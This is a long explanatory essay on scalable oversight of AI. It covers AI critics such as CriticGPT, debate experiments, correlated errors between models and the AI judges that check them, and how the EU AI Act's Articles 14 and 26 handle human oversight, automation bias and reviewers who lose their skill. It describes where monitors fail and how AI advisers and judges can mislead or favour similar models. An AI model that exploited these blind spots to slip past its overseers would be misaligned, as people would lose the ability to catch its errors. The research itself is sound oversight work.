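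McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI then trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that they could train and test CriticGPT against known answers. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

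In *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. These reviewers also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

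The researchers also ran the critic on answers of all kinds that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who rechecked the answer with its comments found it substantially worse than the first rating in 24% of cases. Without a critic, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people using the critic rechecked only the answers it had flagged, but picking out which answers to recheck is also useful.

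### One judgement with a debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical debate procedure. The judge reads a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks, and records whether she thinks it is true and how confident she is. One AI must argue that the claim is true and the other that it is false, and both can cite sources. In each of three rounds, the AIs speak in turn, and the judge can then question either one.

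The AI arguing that the claim is false might cite a test in which cloth filtered particles well. Its opponent might reply that the test used several layers of cloth clamped to a machine, which shows little about a mask on someone's face. The judge could then ask the first AI for a study of people wearing the masks. If it can't name one, she has a reason to side with its opponent, though she has never read a paper on masks. After the third round, she gives her final answer and her confidence in it.

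The best-known early test of debate with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The AIs debated questions about a text that they could read but the judges could not. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single AI adviser was more persuasive.

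This is a large effect, but the judges didn't have a text that would have settled the question, and the debaters could tell them what it said. Overseers often have the whole text but can't follow it, so a quotation helps them less.

### Debates about controversial and unfamiliar claims

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. In 448 debates, the share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for both groups. In another 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% kept it.

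The single adviser is a weak baseline for judging debate, because a real AI is usually right more than half the time. The published figures imply that judges were correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to an adviser that was right three quarters of the time, they would have been correct in about 72% of sessions, slightly more than after a debate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate protects people from a bad adviser than that it works better than a good one.

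In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, with 507 people in all. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no significant difference.

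The improvement is real, but only about 90 people judged in that condition, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing between two answers. Voting among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

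### Help that failed or misled

The most discouraging results come from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to an AI that was right 75% of the time. They scored 71%, lower than if they had copied the AI's answers. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong but gave no clear benefit overall.

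In the second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also got an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who did the same research with no AI also scored 73%, though that group is too small for a precise comparison.

The research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people who found support for any detail of an answer took it as support for the conclusion. In the Lojban example, someone might confirm that the AI had translated the first half of a sentence correctly, even though both possible answers began with the same words.

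Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using one of these methods beat judges who simply consulted a modern AI that chose its own answer. The later debate experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its adviser also had to defend an assigned answer.

### More accurate and more dependent

Even when an aid works, the person may contribute less than before. In the summary experiment, raters with AI help listed about one and a half times as many flaws as raters without it. But about two thirds of those flaws came from the AI, so assisted raters wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. They edited just 15.3% of the ones they took from the AI.

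Some of this is sensible, since raters don't need to write up a flaw that is already on the screen. But a rater who starts with a good list of flaws has less reason to search for others, and her improved score doesn't show how much she searched. CriticGPT's users also deleted its comments more often than they added new ones. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

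The central difficulty with scalable oversight is that a better critic makes the judge more accurate today but also gives her more reason to stop checking. If she does stop, she may be less able to notice when the critic fails. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar "dependency trap", in which people want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce, but need expert judgement to know whether the help is reliable.

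People who use the same AI critic may also stop judging independently of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four raters this is only a hint, but the effect is worth testing because conferences use several reviewers to get independent opinions.

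### When the critic has the same blind spots

How much an AI critic helps a reviewer depends heavily on which errors it misses. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer working alone would find 40 of the errors. She then gets a critic that never raises a false alarm, and she acts on everything it flags. If she also keeps searching, she finds 40% of the errors the critic misses.

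| | Critic misses 20% of errors | Critic misses 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the critic flags | 80 | 30 |
| Errors left if she also searches herself | 12 | 42 |
| Errors left if she only checks the flags | 20 | 70 |
| Errors left if she has no critic | 60 | 60 |

The first critic helps even a reviewer who relies on it completely. The second, which shares most of the AI's blind spots, still helps a reviewer who keeps looking for errors herself. But if she stops looking, she misses ten more errors than she would without a critic.

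She would find it hard to tell which critic she had. The second one flags fewer outputs, which makes the AI look more accurate. If she believed that it caught 80% of errors, she would conclude from 30 flags that the AI had made about 38 errors and that 8 were left, when in fact 70 were left. To find out, somebody would have to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs without using the critic.

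Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how far AI models share mistakes. They started from a measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 84%, k is 0.11 and each makes 20% of the other's mistakes. If they agree on 94%, k is 0.67 and they share 70% of their mistakes. If a critic misses the errors it would have made itself, the better critic in the table corresponds to 84% agreement and the worse one to 94%, even though the higher figure sounds more reassuring.

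Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. They applied it to 130 models on multiple-choice tests, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy, that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model, for instance, judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). These are correlations, and the models are now old.

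Later work mostly supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge share errors.

An employer that buys its AI critic from a different company can't assume the critic's errors will be independent of those of the AI it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer shared more errors, which gives some support for using a second vendor. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

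None of these studies measured how many errors a critic leaves for a human reviewer, so the 70% in the example is still made up. A model can find a fault in an answer that it would have given itself, as the critic of summaries did. But tests of a critic should use the AI's own mistakes as far as possible. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs their contractors inserted were quite different from the ones language models naturally make, and a critic could do well on inserted bugs but badly on natural ones.

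### Evidence to check or a verdict to accept

An aid can point a judge to something she can check, or it can tell her the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches at Google DeepMind. Raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and the researchers showed different groups different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure of its verdict.

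Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right around 85% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters.

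Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which the assistant argued for both verdicts. The debate made no difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored it. It had one turn and no questions from the judge, so it was a weaker aid than the three-round version.

Quotations probably worked because raters still had to interpret them. But evidence doesn't always help. Experts thought that only about 40% of the items on the AI-written lists of things to look up would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and the people using the lists had already seen the AI's verdict. An AI can also mislead a judge by overlooking the one source that contradicts a claim, even if every quotation it shows is real.

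CriticGPT's comment about the folder falls between the two. It gives a verdict that the code is insecure, but it also gives the reviewer a way to test that verdict. A comment that the code is "poorly structured" would be much harder for her to test. Companies could ask critics to attach a test, a quotation or a counterexample to every objection, so that reviewers can reject bad objections quickly.

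Jain and colleagues then accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and sent only the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. Several raters, helped by quotations, voted on each of these sentences. The combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This is good evidence that people can still improve on an AI that is better than they are on average.

It also leaves the assistant's confident answers unchecked, which matters if AIs share blind spots. The published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. Those errors made up more than half of all its errors and about three quarters of the errors that remained in the combined system. A critic from another company could look for them, but it might be confident about the same wrong answers. Having people check a random sample of the confident answers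 would at least show how many were wrong.

### What judges can do without the help

These experiments measured how accurately people judged while they had the help, or right after reading a debate. None of them randomly assigned people to use a critic or debate for some time and then tested how well they judged without it.

Jain and colleagues came closest. When they returned to the same pool of raters after it had gained more practice, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then quotations no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The rise in unaided accuracy is encouraging because many in the pool had used an AI assistant. But the researchers did not compare those who had used one with those who had not, so the improvement may have come from unaided practice or from weaker raters dropping out.

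Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over by asking some judges a different question from the one they had just seen debated. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right, up from 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit does carry over, but the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear result would show only that people had learned some facts about the topic, not that they had learned to judge an argument alone.

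The AI conference AAAI tried out AI-written reviews of the papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents valued these reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Some feared that relying on them would gradually make people worse at reviewing, but the pilot did not test this.

A company that employs raters could test without much difficulty whether relying on an AI critic's verdicts weakens their own ability to find errors. It could randomly assign raters to a critic that gives verdicts, a tool that only shows evidence, or no help, then have them all review the same planted errors unaided after three months. The set should include errors the critic is known to miss, since people still have to catch those. If raters who had used the evidence tool did as well as those who had worked alone, while those who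 had used the critic did worse, companies would have a reason to prefer the evidence tool even where the critic's verdicts were more accurate.

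## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Polyp detectors and mammogram software would probably count as high-risk.

The oversight rule may not cover coding agents, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also think the oversight duties are a poor fit for agents, because companies build agents to run largely without people.

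### What providers must make possible

The Act divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen showing which facts led to a refusal. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second official check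 large claims.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
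- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Most of the list concerns epistemic access and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Only the mention of automation bias has much to do with attention, and nothing on the list concerns whether the overseer wants to find errors.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names, so it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. The provider only has to enable awareness of the bias. This is a weak requirement, because a radiologist can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong rating. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias depends on how the deployer organises the work, yet only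 the provider has an explicit duty to address it.

The European Parliament had warned that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act's final recitals, which explain its purpose, no longer contain this warning. Article 14 therefore covers relying too much on an AI's current output, but does not mention that overseers may lose the skill to judge it.

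Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are probably among the main users.

The word "separately" affects how many errors the second check catches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. But some false matches are harder for everyone to spot because the two people look alike. If each checker confirms 10% of the easy false matches and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, both will confirm 13%. If the second checker signs whatever the first has confirmed, the figure stays at 30%.

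### What deployers owe

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties to monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff and resources as they like.

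Neither article defines "necessary competence". *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) noted the same gap in the drafts, which also didn't specify how far overseers could use AI to help them. The final articles don't specify this either. An employer could apparently give its reviewers an AI critic, and neither article would explicitly require it to check whether they could still judge the work without one.

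### When the duties apply

Neither duty applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards were late and so were the national arrangements for enforcing the rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

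| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, however old | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private lender that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply.

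The amendment also weakened employers' duty to ensure that staff who work with any AI system understand AI well enough. Employers now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains.

### A reviewer whose skill has faded

Suppose an official named Ingrid decided disability claims by hand for ten years. In 2027 her office bought an AI that recommends a decision on each claim, and since then she has only checked its recommendations. Nobody has tested her, so nobody knows that by 2031 her accuracy without the AI has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the share of the AI's errors she catches has fallen from 80% to 30%.

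| Requirement | What the file shows | What is true of Ingrid |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice malfunctions | A manual and a training certificate | She knows its general limits but misses most of its errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the login screen | She could define it, and she shows it |
| Interpret the output | A guide to the scores | She reads them correctly |
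| Override the system | A working "reject" button | She can use it but seldom sees a reason to |
| Stop the system | A tested procedure | She knows how |
| Competence, training, authority and support | Ten years' experience, a course and a written mandate | She has the authority but has lost much of the competence |

The provider has arguably met Article 14, since it supplied a system that a competent person could oversee. The natural reading of Article 26 is that an overseer must have the necessary competence for as long as she does the job, so Ingrid's office is breaking that rule. But the article sets no test of competence and no interval for checking it.

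Her office is unlikely to notice. It has to monitor how the AI operates, which is not the same as monitoring Ingrid. The office can see from its logs that she approves more recommendations than she used to, but this would also happen if the AI had improved. If it deletes logs after six months, it can't compare her recent decisions with older ones. Ingrid probably wouldn't notice either, just as the Finnish accountants didn't realise what they had forgotten until their software was gone. Claimants may appeal wrongful refusals but have little reason to report wrongful payments.

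A claimant might also use data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a claimant could argue that the AI was really deciding Ingrid's cases. But someone would first have to show how heavily she relied on it.

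Ingrid's office would probably pass an inspection based on a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest that such a list might include whether the overseer "has received adequate training" and whether there is a stop button, and the office could tick both. They also describe an alternative, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while someone records whether they detect its errors and correctly override it. That would expose the problem within days, but it costs more and requires people who know how to run such studies. It is also unclear how often an employer should repeat the test, for example after each update or change of staff.

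### Green's case for evidence first

Ingrid's office illustrates an argument that Ben Green made before the Act was passed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents. He concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

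The laws in Green's survey vary in how much they require of the human. The EU's data protection law is among the least demanding, because it restricts only decisions made "solely" by machine. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Langer and colleagues add that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require human involvement, but less specifically than the EU. Ingrid makes the final decision on every claim, so a rule like Canada's would not by itself reveal her problem.

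Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

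Green's first claim now looks too sweeping. The Swedish radiologists often overruled their AI, and screening caught more cancers with it than without it. But Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. People seem able to oversee AI in some jobs but not others, which is a good reason to require evidence for each job.

But evidence gathered before adoption can go out of date. In 2027 Ingrid still remembered how to decide claims by hand and would have passed any reasonable test. An agency would have to repeat the test for as long as it used the system, but both of Green's stages come before the system is in use.

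### Laux's institutions that expect failure

Laux starts from much the same evidence as Green but puts more weight on what happens after adoption. In democratic theory, citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because its elections, courts and limits on power are designed on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail. Laux wants organisations to make the same assumption about overseers, and distinguishes first-degree overseers, such as Ingrid, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who correct decisions afterwards, for example by auditing logs. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives.

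Laux proposes six principles:

1. Organisations justify their use of the system.
2. Oversight roles are periodically renewed or rotated.
3. Several people share in decisions.
4. Each institution has a limited remit.
5. People can challenge decisions in court.
6. Organisations are open about how oversight works, including the results of any tests of it.

The most useful of these for Ingrid would be published test results and a colleague who independently decides some of the same claims. Rotation might help if she spent part of each year deciding claims without the AI. But its main purpose is to keep overseers impartial, and an office that moved people too quickly would never have an experienced reviewer. Auditors can lose their skills too, especially if they use the same AI to check her work.

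The six principles are a design proposal that Laux derives from political theory rather than from experiments on overseers. But they address a problem that Green's approval process would miss, because someone keeps looking for failures after the system is approved.

### The data protection supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) took up Laux's principles in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025. The document gives practical advice and does not interpret the law. Much of it describes organisations that had a human in place and wrongly assumed this was enough.

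Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it in theory but not in practice, because they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Child-welfare caseworkers in Wisconsin had a similar problem with a required assessment.

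EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training in how the AI works might not change that.

The guidance recommends that employers give reviewers enough time and show them examples of the system's failures during training, which research suggests reduces automation bias. It also recommends regular outside audits of how far people depend on the AI. One such audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool. It is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether anyone was checking, and the same is true of the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

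For work that isn't urgent, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's, which would help to detect automation bias. EDPS also suggests inserting simulated anomalies, as airports do with planted threats. It warns that reviewing only a sample of decisions leaves people outside the sample exposed to errors, and that the review often comes after the harm is done. This is a serious objection to relying on sampling to protect claimants. It matters much less if the purpose is to measure how well reviewers perform, because a random sample can do that well.

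### What a law can measure

Regulators can't easily measure awareness or good intentions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that even automation bias will be hard to prove in a legal dispute, partly because nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been for many decisions. But legislators could require three things an inspector can check.

Deployers could be required to test their reviewers every year on cases with known errors, and to report the catch and false alarm rates. The pass mark should vary by job, since missing a cancer is worse than missing a small overpayment. If people can still do the work alone, reviewers should do part of the test without the AI. Ingrid's decline would then show up both with and without the AI. Where there is no agreed right answer, as with many questions of fairness, the test could cover only factual mistakes.

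Time per case is easy to record, but it can only show when oversight is inadequate. If Ingrid closes 240 claims in an eight-hour day, she has an average of two minutes for each. If a file takes six minutes to read, she can't have read more than a third of them. A longer average would not show that she was paying attention, so a legal minimum could rule out the worst workloads, but meeting it wouldn't prove that oversight was effective.

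A written mandate is weak evidence that reviewers have the authority to refuse, as the Polish advisers found. An inspector could ask how often managers reversed a reviewer's rejections, and whether reviewers who rejected more got worse appraisals. A low number of rejections is ambiguous, because the AI may be good or the reviewer may be inattentive or frightened. The inspector could also follow a planted error that a reviewer had rejected, to see whether the rejection stood or somebody higher up quietly approved the case.

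These tests would burden small employers, but the provider could spread the cost across its customers. Article 14 already allows the provider to identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and a set of test cases could be one of them. Since the provider would benefit from an easy test, a public authority should choose at least some of the cases.

This may not require another change to the Act. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could use them to explain that "necessary competence" means competence the deployer has recently tested. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but they would give Ingrid's office a reason to find out how many errors she still catches.
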